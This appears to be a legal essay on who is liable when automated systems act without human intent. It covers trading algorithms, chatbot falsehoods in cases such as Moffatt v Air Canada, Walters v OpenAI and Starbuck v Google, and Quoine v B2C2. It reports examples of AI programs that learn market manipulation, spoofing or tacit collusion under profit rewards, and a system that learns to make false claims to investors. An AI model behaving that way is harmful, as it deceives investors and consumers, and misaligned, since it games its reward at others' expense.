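Recklessness, which is enough under the CFTC's 2011 rule, is easier to prove than intent. Courts that accept it in securities cases define it narrowly, as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading others. The defendant must have known about the danger, unless it was so obvious that he can be presumed to have known. The published experiments make it harder for a trading firm to call learned manipulation unforeseeable. But missing a risk that a careful engineer would have found in the research literature is evidence of negligence, and proving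 recklessness would still require showing that the firm's staff knew about the danger or that it was glaring.

A warning can change this. Suppose a compliance officer reports that the program lost money in the window on 40 of the last 45 days, and that the fund's contract gained on the same days. If the head of trading reads the report and leaves the program running, the case for recklessness is strong from that day, because he now knows about the danger. If he also replies that the contract's gains cover the losses, he has probably adopted the strategy as his own, and the CFTC could argue that he intends the artificial price.

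Another difficulty is that the 2011 rule and the main securities fraud rule cover deceptive or manipulative conduct, and the program made real trades at real prices. Courts disagree about whether such trades can be manipulative. Some have said they can be if the trader's purpose was to move the price. In *Markowski v. SEC* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that purpose alone could make real trades manipulative. That reasoning is hard to apply to the fund's trades before the warning, which had no human purpose behind them except profit. For trades after the warning, a court would still have to decide whether recklessness is enough when purpose is what makes the trades wrongful.

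The other experiments would lead to different results:

- **Learned spoofing.** Recklessness is not enough. A firm that merely suspects its program of spoofing may escape liability under the spoofing statute, unless it deliberately avoids finding out. A firm that understands the pattern and keeps the program running arguably intends each later cancellation.
- **Social media posts.** This is the easiest case for recklessness. A firm that lets a program publish claims about shares it owns, with a reward for profit and nobody checking the claims, has created an obvious danger of misleading investors.
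- **Trading less together.** There may be no violation at all. The programs in Dou and colleagues' experiment sent no false signals, and their owners never agreed on anything.

### Duties that do not depend on intent

American regulators can also ask whether a firm controlled its program properly. Under the CFTC's Regulation 166.3, firms registered with the agency must diligently supervise how their staff handle accounts and other business. The CFTC can enforce this duty without proving intent or market manipulation. A fund that ignored the compliance report would have trouble showing that it was diligent. However, some firms that trade only their own money do not have to register.

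The SEC's equivalent power is less useful here because it applies when a broker fails to supervise "another person who commits such a violation", and a program is not a person. If no employee broke the law, there may be no violation that the broker failed to prevent. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, has a broader rule that requires brokers to have a reasonable system of supervision whether or not anyone has committed a violation.

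The SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010 requires brokers that send orders to an exchange to have automatic controls that block orders above set financial limits or with obviously wrong prices or sizes. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, whose faulty software sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes in August 2012 while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty. Nobody had intended the faulty orders, and the SEC did not have to allege that anyone had.

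These controls are better at catching a malfunction than a profitable strategy. Knight's orders were absurd, but the fund's program might buy ordinary amounts at ordinary prices, well within its limits. Only someone who looked at the trades and the benchmark contract together would see the problem. In futures markets, the CFTC once proposed requiring trading firms to test their algorithms and set their own risk controls. It withdrew the proposal in 2020 and instead gave exchanges general principles for managing the risks of electronic trading.

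### The European definition

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, defines manipulation partly by the effect of the trades. Under Article 12, a person manipulates a market by trading, placing an order or doing anything else that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The same applies to conduct that secures, or is likely to secure, the price at an abnormal or artificial level. This part of the definition does not mention intent. Another part covers any behaviour that manipulates the calculation of a benchmark, and the article also mentions algorithmic trading.

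In *IMC Securities* (2011), a case under the previous EU law, the Court of Justice held that a price could be artificial even if it lasted only briefly. A program that distorts a benchmark for a few minutes can therefore fall within the definition.

A European regulator would have a much simpler case against the fund than the CFTC would. It would have to show that the purchases produced an abnormal price or distorted the benchmark, and it could then fine the fund even if no one there had noticed. The maximum fine for a company must be at least €15 million or 15% of annual turnover. The managers' knowledge could still affect the size of the fine, because regulators must consider how far the firm was responsible.

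Reasons also matter in a defence. A trader accused of sending false signals or securing an abnormal price can escape liability by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice the regulator accepts. The trader must prove this, so a fund that cannot explain why its program bought in the window loses the defence. In an American case, being unable to explain the trades might help the fund, because it would suggest that nobody there had planned them.

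The regulation is less strict about statements. Someone who spreads false information is liable only if he knew, or ought to have known, that it was false or misleading. For a program like Byrd's, liability would therefore depend on whether the firm should have known what the posts contained, which is close to ordinary negligence. Programs that merely trade less than they could may escape European law, as they do American law, because each order is genuine and the firms have had no contact.

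Intent matters again in criminal cases. A separate 2014 directive requires every member state except Denmark to treat market manipulation as a crime at least when it is serious and "committed intentionally", with a maximum prison sentence of at least four years. Member states can also criminalise reckless manipulation. A company can be criminally liable if a senior person committed the offence for its benefit, or if a senior person's poor supervision allowed someone under the company's authority to commit it. Either way, a person must have committed the offence.

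### Testing before trading

EU law also requires investment firms to take precautions before a program causes harm. Under Article 17 of MiFID II, the main EU law on investment firms, firms that use trading algorithms must have controls to ensure their systems cannot be used to break the Market Abuse Regulation. More detailed rules from 2017 require firms to test a trading algorithm before using it or substantially updating it, and to make sure it does not behave in unintended ways. Firms must also monitor its orders for signs of manipulation and be able to cancel all of them at once.

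These rules suit learned manipulation better than a limit on order size does, because "unintended" behaviour includes a strategy that nobody planned. But they were written largely for programs that change only when an engineer changes them. If a program keeps learning while it trades, it is unclear when its gradual changes add up to a substantial update that the firm must test.

What a firm tests also matters. The fund's program would do well on a test that measures only profit and stability. A better test, suggested by Tran and Yu's method, is to run two copies of the same simulated market and remove only the benchmark contract from one. If the program then stops buying in the window, the contract was the reason for the purchases, and a manager who sees that result can no longer say he didn't know that.

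### What regulators have said since 2025

American financial regulators have mostly warned about the risk without writing new rules for it. In February 2025, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in a speech that AI agents directed to maximise profit might converge on coordinated market manipulation. In June 2025, the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal on firms' use of predictive technology. That proposal dealt with conflicts of interest between firms and their customers, and would not have settled who is responsible when a program learns to manipulate a market.

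FINRA's oversight report of December 2025 covers a risk closer to the one in the experiments. In it, FINRA warned brokers that an AI agent with a badly designed reward could make decisions that harm investors or markets, and that agents might act without human approval or beyond their authority. The report creates no new legal duties, but a broker that has read it and then gives a program a reward like the fund's will find it harder to claim it had no warning.

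The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in April 2025 that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It also said they could facilitate collusion or manipulation without their human managers intending or knowing it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but not trading. Trading programs in the EU therefore remain mainly subject to the market abuse and testing rules, which apply whether or not the programs learn.

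## Who answers for a chatbot's false statement, and must anyone have meant it?

The shop chatbot described earlier told a customer she could return a coat within ninety days, when the shop's policy allowed thirty. Chatbots built on language models make such mistakes, which engineers call hallucinations, because the models generate text that is likely to come next, and a likely answer is sometimes false. Nobody at the shop wrote the chatbot's answer, and probably nobody there has read it.

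How much intent matters depends on the legal claim. Consumer law requires the least fault and fraud the most, with negligence in between. If a chatbot invents something damaging about a person, defamation law applies, and the fault required depends on the country and how well known the person is.

### Misleading without meaning to

The shop has probably broken Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices even if the company was neither dishonest nor careless. A reasonable customer would believe the shop's own chatbot, and the length of a return period matters to someone buying a coat. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show essentially nothing more under its 1983 policy statement on deception.

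It is less clear that the FTC could get her money back. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court took away the power the agency had mostly used to obtain refunds. To use its main remaining power, the agency must show either that the company broke an FTC rule or that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. A single hallucination would probably not meet that test. Individuals cannot sue under the Act, but most state consumer laws let customers sue, so those laws are often more useful to her.

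One of the FTC's first chatbot cases concerned DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. Under an order that became final in February 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and may not advertise its service as a match for a real lawyer without evidence. People wrote DoNotPay's advertising, so the case does not settle how the agency would treat a statement written by a chatbot alone, although the legal test does not depend on who wrote the statement.

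Australia has a clearer example of a company that broke consumer law through its software. The hotel comparison site Trivago advertised that it would help people find the best price for a room. For each hotel, its algorithm picked one offer to display most prominently. The algorithm considered price but also gave a lot of weight to how much each booking site would pay Trivago for a click. In 66.8% of listings, the prominent offer was not the cheapest.

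The Australian Consumer Law bans conduct in trade that is misleading or likely to mislead, and a company can break it while acting honestly. The Federal Court ruled against Trivago in January 2020, after hearing experts explain how its algorithm worked. The judge compared what the site led travellers to expect with what the algorithm did, and did not have to find that anyone had wanted to mislead them. Trivago lost its appeal, and in 2022 the court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million. Australian judges do consider whether the conduct was deliberate when they set the size of such a penalty.

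In 2026 guidance, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority likewise told businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does for them, just as they are for what an employee does, even if another company supplied the agent.

A notice that the chatbot may make mistakes is a weak defence to this kind of claim. The FTC has long maintained that small print does not cure a misleading statement. A shop that offers to answer questions about its policy also cannot easily argue that customers should have looked it up.

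### Air Canada's careless chatbot

A customer who sues for negligence must prove carelessness as well as a false statement. The best-known negligence ruling about a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims decision by Rivers (2024) for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The answer linked to a page of the website with the opposite rule, that passengers could not claim the fare after travelling. Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and later a return flight, applied for the lower fare six days after the death, and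 spent months trying to get the refund.

Moffatt had to prove five things: that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. The airline could say little against most of these points. Its representative had admitted in an email that the chatbot used "misleading words", and Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

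Carelessness should have been harder to prove, because Air Canada gave Rivers no information about what kind of chatbot it was or how anyone had tested it. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, since it could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. This comes close to treating the wrong answer as proof of carelessness. An airline that showed it had tested the chatbot on its fare rules and corrected errors quickly might have won on this point. The customer could then have relied on consumer law, or argued that the chatbot's promise had become part of the contract.

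Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is just part of a company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on it. Even if the chatbot had been a person, the argument would have been weak, because companies are routinely liable for what their employees tell customers. The idea of a chatbot as a separate legal entity may sound less strange in future, as Delaware officials unveiled a plan in July 2026 to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal (2026).

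Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that Rivers calculated should have cost C$979.48. Rivers awarded the difference of C$650.88, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* is far better known than its legal weight justifies. Rivers decided it on written submissions, other courts do not have to follow it, and Air Canada never produced the contract terms it relied on. Hedley (2024), who circulated the ruling to a legal discussion list, called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in a commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on people's liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance.

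The step may be even smaller than that. Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many companies' chatbots still chose among scripted answers. If someone at Air Canada had typed the wrong rule into a script, the chatbot's error was not a hallucination.

### Defamation without fault

English law has traditionally required no fault for defamation. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper had printed a comic sketch about a churchwarden called Artemus Jones who was in France with a woman other than his wife. The newspaper said it had invented the character. A barrister named Artemus Jones sued, his friends testified that they thought the article was about him, and the House of Lords upheld an award of £1,750. The writer's intentions were no defence, because a libel depends on what readers understand. On that reasoning, a company could be liable for its chatbot's false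 claim that someone committed a crime, even if nobody at the company had heard of that person.

A claimant in England must now also show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. This is difficult if the chatbot gave the false answer to one person who did not believe it, as Tedone (2026) points out in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. Chatbots also give different answers to different users, so it is hard to establish how many people saw a claim. Tedone considers who published a false answer, if anyone did, to be one of the hardest questions in this area.

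A German court has answered that question for AI search summaries. In January 2026, people who searched Google for a Munich publisher and a German word for "scam" saw an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes above the ordinary search results. It began with "Yes" and described the publisher as having dubious business practices, including subscription traps and frequent changes of name. The summary had confused the publisher with other companies, and an article cited as its source did not mention the publisher.

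In May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google not to repeat most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Under German law, a person must prove fault to get damages for a false and damaging statement, but not to have it stopped. The court therefore did not need to ask what Google knew. It had to decide whether the summary was Google's own statement or a display of what other people had written, because German law imposes much lighter duties on a search engine that only displays links.

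The judges held that the summary was Google's own statement. It had its own wording and structure, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence how it worked. The judges added that the publisher could not sue the linked websites, since they had never made the false claims, so it would have no one to sue if Google was not responsible either.

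Google replied that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared the summary to a newspaper headline, which can be defamatory even if the article beneath it corrects the false impression. They added that AI summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every one.

The judges also gave Google's right to free speech less weight than usual, because the opinions in the summary came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's convictions. In an American defamation case, by contrast, the absence of a mind behind the words usually helps the defendant.

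The ruling is not final, and Connor reports that Google said it would appeal. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) writes that the falsehood was ordinary but the theory of liability was not. Days after the ruling, a Berlin court took a different view in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin judges held that users understand AI summaries to be digests of other websites, and that the search engine provides only the technical framework.

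Grünecker, a law firm, thinks the Berlin approach fits AI search better. That approach is persuasive when a summary accurately reports what a website says, since the website is then the source of any falsehood. It works badly in the Munich publisher's case, because no website had made the claim about the publisher.

### Mark Walters and the value of a warning

Defamation is harder to prove under American law, where a private person usually has to show negligence and a public figure has to show actual malice, meaning a knowing or reckless falsehood.

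In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary containing an invented accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found the answer suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

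Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her order at length. She held that the answer was not defamatory because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as a statement of fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT make things up before, had received repeated warnings about errors, and knew the lawsuit was more recent than the program's information.

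Cason also found no negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that OpenAI was careless to release a program it knew would hallucinate, but Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, since a developer could then be liable however careful it was.

Walters also failed to show actual malice. He counted as a public figure, with an audience of 1.2 million for each 15-minute segment of his show, and he did not rebut expert testimony that OpenAI led the industry in efforts to reduce errors. He admitted that he had suffered no loss, and he could not obtain punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

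Cason relied on OpenAI's warnings both to decide what the answer meant to its reader and to assess whether OpenAI was at fault. The warnings are more convincing as evidence of what the answer meant to Riehl, who had read them and knew from experience that they were true. Someone who has never caught a chatbot in an error might skip the warning and believe the answer. Tedone doubts that the assumption about reasonable users will hold as people come to rely on AI at work.

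On fault, Cason wrote that the warnings "negate any possibility" of a finding of actual malice, as quoted in *OpenAI Wins Defamation Case Over ChatGPT’s Invented Allegations*. This is too broad, because a general warning shows that a company is open about the risk of errors but cannot show whether it knew a particular claim was false. A newspaper that knowingly printed a lie would not escape liability just because its front page said it sometimes made mistakes.

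Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may not be true and then tells it anyway. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), his lawyers wrote that libel law would be very different if "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" were enough. Goldman thought the lawsuit terrible, but he similarly writes that lawsuits of this kind will end if warnings alone defeat liability.

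### A solar company with real losses

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a much better case than Walters. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, its sales staff noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had learned from Google that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but no government had ever sued the company.

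Wolf River blames Google's AI Overviews and sued Google in March 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the company's complaint, which describes a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claims were false. Wolf River puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

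These customers believed what they read, so Google cannot easily argue, as OpenAI did, that the reader knew the statement was false. Wolf River appears to be a private figure in defamation law and would then have to prove only negligence.

Wolf River still needs evidence of what a careful company would have done, which Walters lacked. Its complaint says that none of the sources cited in Google's summary contained the claims. That suggests a possible precaution of automatically checking whether the cited pages support a damaging statement before displaying it. The Munich judges thought Google could make that comparison. If Wolf River can show that such checks were practical in 2024, it will have a standard of care to measure Google against, without having to argue that every hallucination is negligent.

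No court has yet ruled on any of this. Google tried to move the case from state to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in January 2026 because Google had missed the 30-day deadline.

### What a company knows after someone complains

Actual malice is hard to apply to chatbots because nobody reads the statement before it reaches the user, whereas a newspaper editor has at least seen the article they approve. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the US Supreme Court held that a publisher is reckless only if it had serious doubts about the truth of what it published. OpenAI's engineers knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented crimes, but they could not have doubted a claim about Walters that they did not know existed.

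It makes no difference if the truth was somewhere in the model's training data. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the case that created the actual malice rule, the newspaper had printed an advertisement with several errors, some of which its own earlier articles contradicted. The Supreme Court held that having those articles in its files did not mean the newspaper knew the advertisement was false, because the people responsible for publishing it had to have known.

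A complaint from the victim can supply that knowledge, at least for later statements. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has tested this against two companies. He sued Meta in April 2025 over false claims by its AI. They settled that August, and he went on to advise Meta on AI bias. He sued Google in Delaware in October 2025.

According to the complaint in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, as summarised by Adams (2026), Google's chatbot Bard falsely linked Starbuck to a white supremacist in 2023. He complained publicly to Google and its chief executive on X. A Google employee contacted him, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. By then, Google had merged Bard into its newer chatbot, Gemini. Starbuck's lawyers wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. Between 14 August and 17 October, Google's AI allegedly produced 22 more false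 statements, including claims that he had sexually assaulted several women and shot a man in the leg.

In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. Google assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI's output can be defamatory, so it did not ask her to decide that question. It argued that Starbuck had not shown damages, publication to other people or actual malice. At this stage, Delaware only requires a plaintiff to describe a claim that could conceivably succeed.

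Adams distinguished Starbuck's case from Walters's partly by whether the company had notice. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer to Riehl was probably false, while Starbuck says he told Google before any of the 22 statements appeared. Adams reasoned that the letters could be evidence of actual malice if they identified those claims, reached the people responsible for the AI's output and led to no correction.

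Starbuck will eventually have to prove that particular people at Google had the required state of mind. Google argued that letters to its lawyers did not show what its engineers knew. Adams would not assume that the legal department had no responsibility for the AI's output, especially since building and running such a system is a team effort. She also would not yet consider Google's warnings to users, because she had no evidence of what they said or who had seen them.

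Starbuck's other evidence is much weaker. He says Google's AI admitted to giving false information about him to 2,843,917 people and to having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he could not call the AI a habitual liar and then rely on its confession. Adams let the allegations stand for now because she could not rule out that the AI understood its own programming. But a chatbot usually has no access to records of what it told other users, and it can invent a precise number as easily as a criminal conviction.

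The letters are better evidence, but they have a gap too. American courts have sometimes held people responsible for leaving a defamatory message on display after being told about it. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeal court ruled that a bar could be liable for writing on its toilet wall if the owner, once told, failed to remove it within a reasonable time. That writing stayed the same after the complaint, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time. The statement someone complained about may never appear again, and the company may have had no warning of the next false one. For example, the company could not learn from a letter about a sexual assault Gemini had invented that Gemini would go on to invent a shooting.

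A court could still find the company reckless if the complaints showed a pattern. Once a company has been warned repeatedly that its chatbot invents crimes for a named person, someone there has reason for serious doubts about the next accusation, even if its details are new. The company also has ways to respond. In 2023, the Australian mayor Brian Hood threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had said he was convicted in a bribery scandal that he had helped expose. By late 2024, users had found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write his name.

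Blocking a name is crude, since it also suppresses true statements and affects everyone else with that name. But a company that can block a name will find it hard to argue that it could do nothing. The option also gives a jury specific questions to judge: who at the company received the complaint, what they could have done, and why they did not do it.

The Munich publisher's experience shows how easily a complaint can fail. Its lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026 and also sent an email, but Google said it could not process complaints sent to that address. They resubmitted the complaint through an online form. A similar summary appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The judges considered whether Google should have to review a summary only after a complaint. They did not need to decide, because the publisher had complained and Google had still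 not checked the summary against its sources. In an American case about a public figure, the same delay might be evidence of carelessness, but it would not by itself show that anyone at Google knew the claims were false.

### Why fraud is hardest to prove

To prove fraud, the customer who bought the coat would have to show the shop's guilty state of mind, and also that she was justified in relying on the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result. Many states require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases.

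The classic English definition of fraud comes from *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of a tram company told investors that it had the right to use steam power. They honestly believed the government's consent was a formality, but the government refused it for most of the line and the company failed. The House of Lords held that this was not fraud, because fraud requires a false statement made knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly. If a chatbot has no beliefs, everything it writes is "without belief in its truth", including the correct answers. The judges plainly had in mind a speaker who could have believed the statement, so the customer has to find a person at the shop whose honesty is in question.

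The customer has a good case if someone instructed the chatbot to promise ninety days in order to close sales. She may also have one if the shop oversold the chatbot. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American civil law, a false statement is also fraudulent if the speaker lacks the confidence in it that he states or implies. If the shop advertised that its chatbot always gets the policy right, while its own tests showed that one answer in ten was wrong, people at the shop made a claim they knew was untrue, and the customer relied on it when she trusted the chatbot. A prominent warning would help the shop, because the shop would no longer be claiming that confidence.

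Complaints can also help prove knowledge in fraud cases, more easily than in defamation cases, because many customers ask the same question and may get the same wrong answer. In February 2023, Air Canada's representative told Moffatt by email that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. If managers had then left the answer in place because it sold tickets, the next grieving passenger it misled could have used that email as evidence that the airline knew the answer was wrong.

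State officials who pursue companies over chatbots that pose as people or professionals have mostly relied on other laws. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation into Meta and Character.AI, a company whose users create and talk to fictional characters. He said their chatbots might be impersonating licensed therapists. He used the state's consumer protection law, which lets him challenge misleading claims without proving common-law fraud.

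In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's owner under its law on medical practice. The state alleges that a chatbot told an investigator it was a licensed psychiatrist and gave an invalid licence number. A rule against unlicensed people presenting themselves as doctors suits this conduct well, because the state does not have to show that anyone at the company wanted users to believe the chatbot's claim. Character.AI tells users that its characters are fictional, but a worried user might reasonably believe a specific answer about a licence despite that general warning.

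Two California laws treat intent differently. A statute that took effect in July 2019 makes it illegal to use a bot with intent to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A company whose chatbot claims to be human when nobody planned for it to do so therefore has a good defence. A newer law, in force since January 2026, bans AI systems from using wording that implies that a licensed human is providing health care. It applies to what the system tells the user and does not require that anyone meant to deceive.

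## Whose state of mind counts when a program acts?

Under California's 2019 bot law, the relevant intent is that of the person using the bot. Few laws are so specific, and many people may be involved in an automated system. One company may train a model, another adapt it for a particular task, a third write the software around it and a fourth put it to work. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper covering England and Wales, lists seven such steps and notes that a separate firm may handle each. The relevant intent could also be that of the user who types in a request, or of the company as a whole.

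A court also has to decide when to assess a person's state of mind. A programmer's intentions are clearest when she writes the code, but this may be months before the program does any harm. Whoever runs the program may learn more about it in the meantime, and perhaps nobody is thinking about it when it acts.

### Selling at 250 times the market price

The leading case on both choices is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market maker, meaning that it constantly offered to buy and sell so that other people could trade. A program called Quoter set these offers using prices from other exchanges.

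B2C2, an English trading firm, used a program that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost single-handedly. The program normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on Quoine's exchange. It would have stopped running if there were too few orders, so Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04. He had first tried "a very high number", then 50, before settling on 10.

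On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to Quoter. Quoter could no longer read prices elsewhere and stopped placing orders, and someone had switched off the alert that would have reported the problem. The existing orders ran down over the next six days. On the night of 19 April, Quoine's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price.

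In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine's software spent roughly 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, one of the two customers, which had only about 13.5 in its account. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued on the basis that completed orders were irreversible under Quoine's terms.

Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 knew it. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a term and the other side actually knows this. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side merely should have known, provided it also behaved unconscionably. Either way, the court had to examine what B2C2 knew about trades that two programs had made overnight.

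### The majority looks to the programmer

Four of the five judges ruled for B2C2 on the contract. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for them, stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input. Such a program does only what its programmer told it to do, so a court can trace its output back to the programmer.

Menon therefore asked whether Boonen, when he wrote in the fallback price, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he was trying to profit from that mistake. The trial judge had found this the most troubling part of the case, but had believed Boonen, who wanted the program to keep running and to protect B2C2 if it ever traded in very strange conditions. Boonen thought such a trade unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might come about.

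Two academics, Low and Mik, had objected that it was unrealistic to credit a programmer with knowledge of a future mistake. Menon replied that the programmer needs to have in mind only the type of mistake, not its details. He also extended the relevant period to the moment of the contract, so a court could take it into account if Boonen had noticed the orders running out and left his program on to exploit that.

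There was no evidence that he had noticed. Early the next morning he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", but by then the programs had made the contracts.

The majority had another reason for rejecting the main claim of mistake. Both programs had worked as written, so the customers were not mistaken about the price in the contract, only in assuming that the exchange would not break down. Menon acknowledged that this reason alone might have decided part of the case, which slightly weakens his discussion of the programmer's knowledge as a precedent.

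### Lord Mance would have undone the trades

Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances of the trades would have thought of them. Any trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and Boonen's email showed that he had. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and using them did not mean accepting whatever they did when a system had obviously failed.

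Mance thought the majority's test was almost impossible to satisfy. Boonen could not have foreseen this particular breakdown, and he could always say that some trades at his fallback price might be genuine. Mance added that the same problem would arise if a mouse chewed through a cable and nobody was at fault.

The majority considered Mance's approach artificial. Both sides had chosen to let programs trade for them and had not bargained for a chance to review each deal first. Traders also need to know that a completed trade will stand. But Mance's test would rarely disturb a trade, because it requires an error so gross that nobody could miss it. He would also have protected any innocent third party who had since bought the bitcoin. His result seems fairer in this case, since B2C2 was keeping money it had never expected to make.

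Mance's test would be harder to use for punishment. He compared it to the law on dishonesty, in which a judge applies ordinary people's standards to the defendant's conduct, but only after establishing what the defendant actually knew. Mance's test credits Boonen with knowledge that he acquired only the next morning. That may justify making a firm return a windfall, but it would be a poor reason to convict someone of fraud.

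### When the programmer foresaw nothing

Suppose Boonen had told B2C2's program only to maximise profit, and it had arrived at the price of 10 bitcoin on its own. It would have tried different offers and made more of the very high ones after these occasionally sold when there were few other orders.

A court can no longer trace the output back to a decision by Boonen about the price. The majority confined its rule to deterministic programs, and the trial judge had expected the law to develop for a computer that might "have a mind of its own". If a court applied the rule to this program anyway, it would probably find that Boonen knew nothing relevant, because he had not foreseen even the type of mistake.

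Events after he switched the program on would then matter more. Menon referred to the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer's. After a few such sales, whoever checks B2C2's accounts might realise that only broken systems pay 10 bitcoin. If she leaves the program on to catch the next one, B2C2 has the necessary knowledge. If nobody checks the accounts, B2C2 may not have that knowledge, although a court could still consider what the firm should have known. Mance's test would give the same result for the learned price as for the typed one, because it depends on the trade and not on how the program arrived at the price.

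The Law Commission describes a similar problem in criminal law. In its example, a company lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that people are more likely to invest if it makes false claims about the company's products, and nobody reads the messages before it sends them. Under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, it is a crime to induce people to invest by knowingly or recklessly making false statements.

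Since the system cannot commit the crime, a prosecutor would have to show that the company knew of the false statements, or was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. The Commission thinks both could be difficult to prove. The company did not know about any particular message, and it may have had good reason to consider the risk remote. In that case, nobody would be criminally liable, even though investors had put in money because of false statements.

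Recklessness looks easier to prove than the Commission suggests if the system is a language model, since a company that uses one to write to investors almost certainly knows that it sometimes produces false statements. The two sides would argue over whether it was unreasonable to send the messages unread. But the prosecutor would still need a person whose awareness counted as the company's. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, passed after the paper came out, allows that person to be any senior manager but does not remove the requirement.

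The Commission does not assume that every such gap needs filling, because people and companies already cause some harm for which nobody is liable. It also gives an example in which the victim is in a better position, where a household robot injures a baby and nobody can explain why. In a negligence claim, the injury can count as foreseeable even if its exact cause was not, because a machine that moves around a home might obviously hurt someone. The makers could still avoid liability by showing that they took reasonable care.

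### Reading a company's intent from its systems

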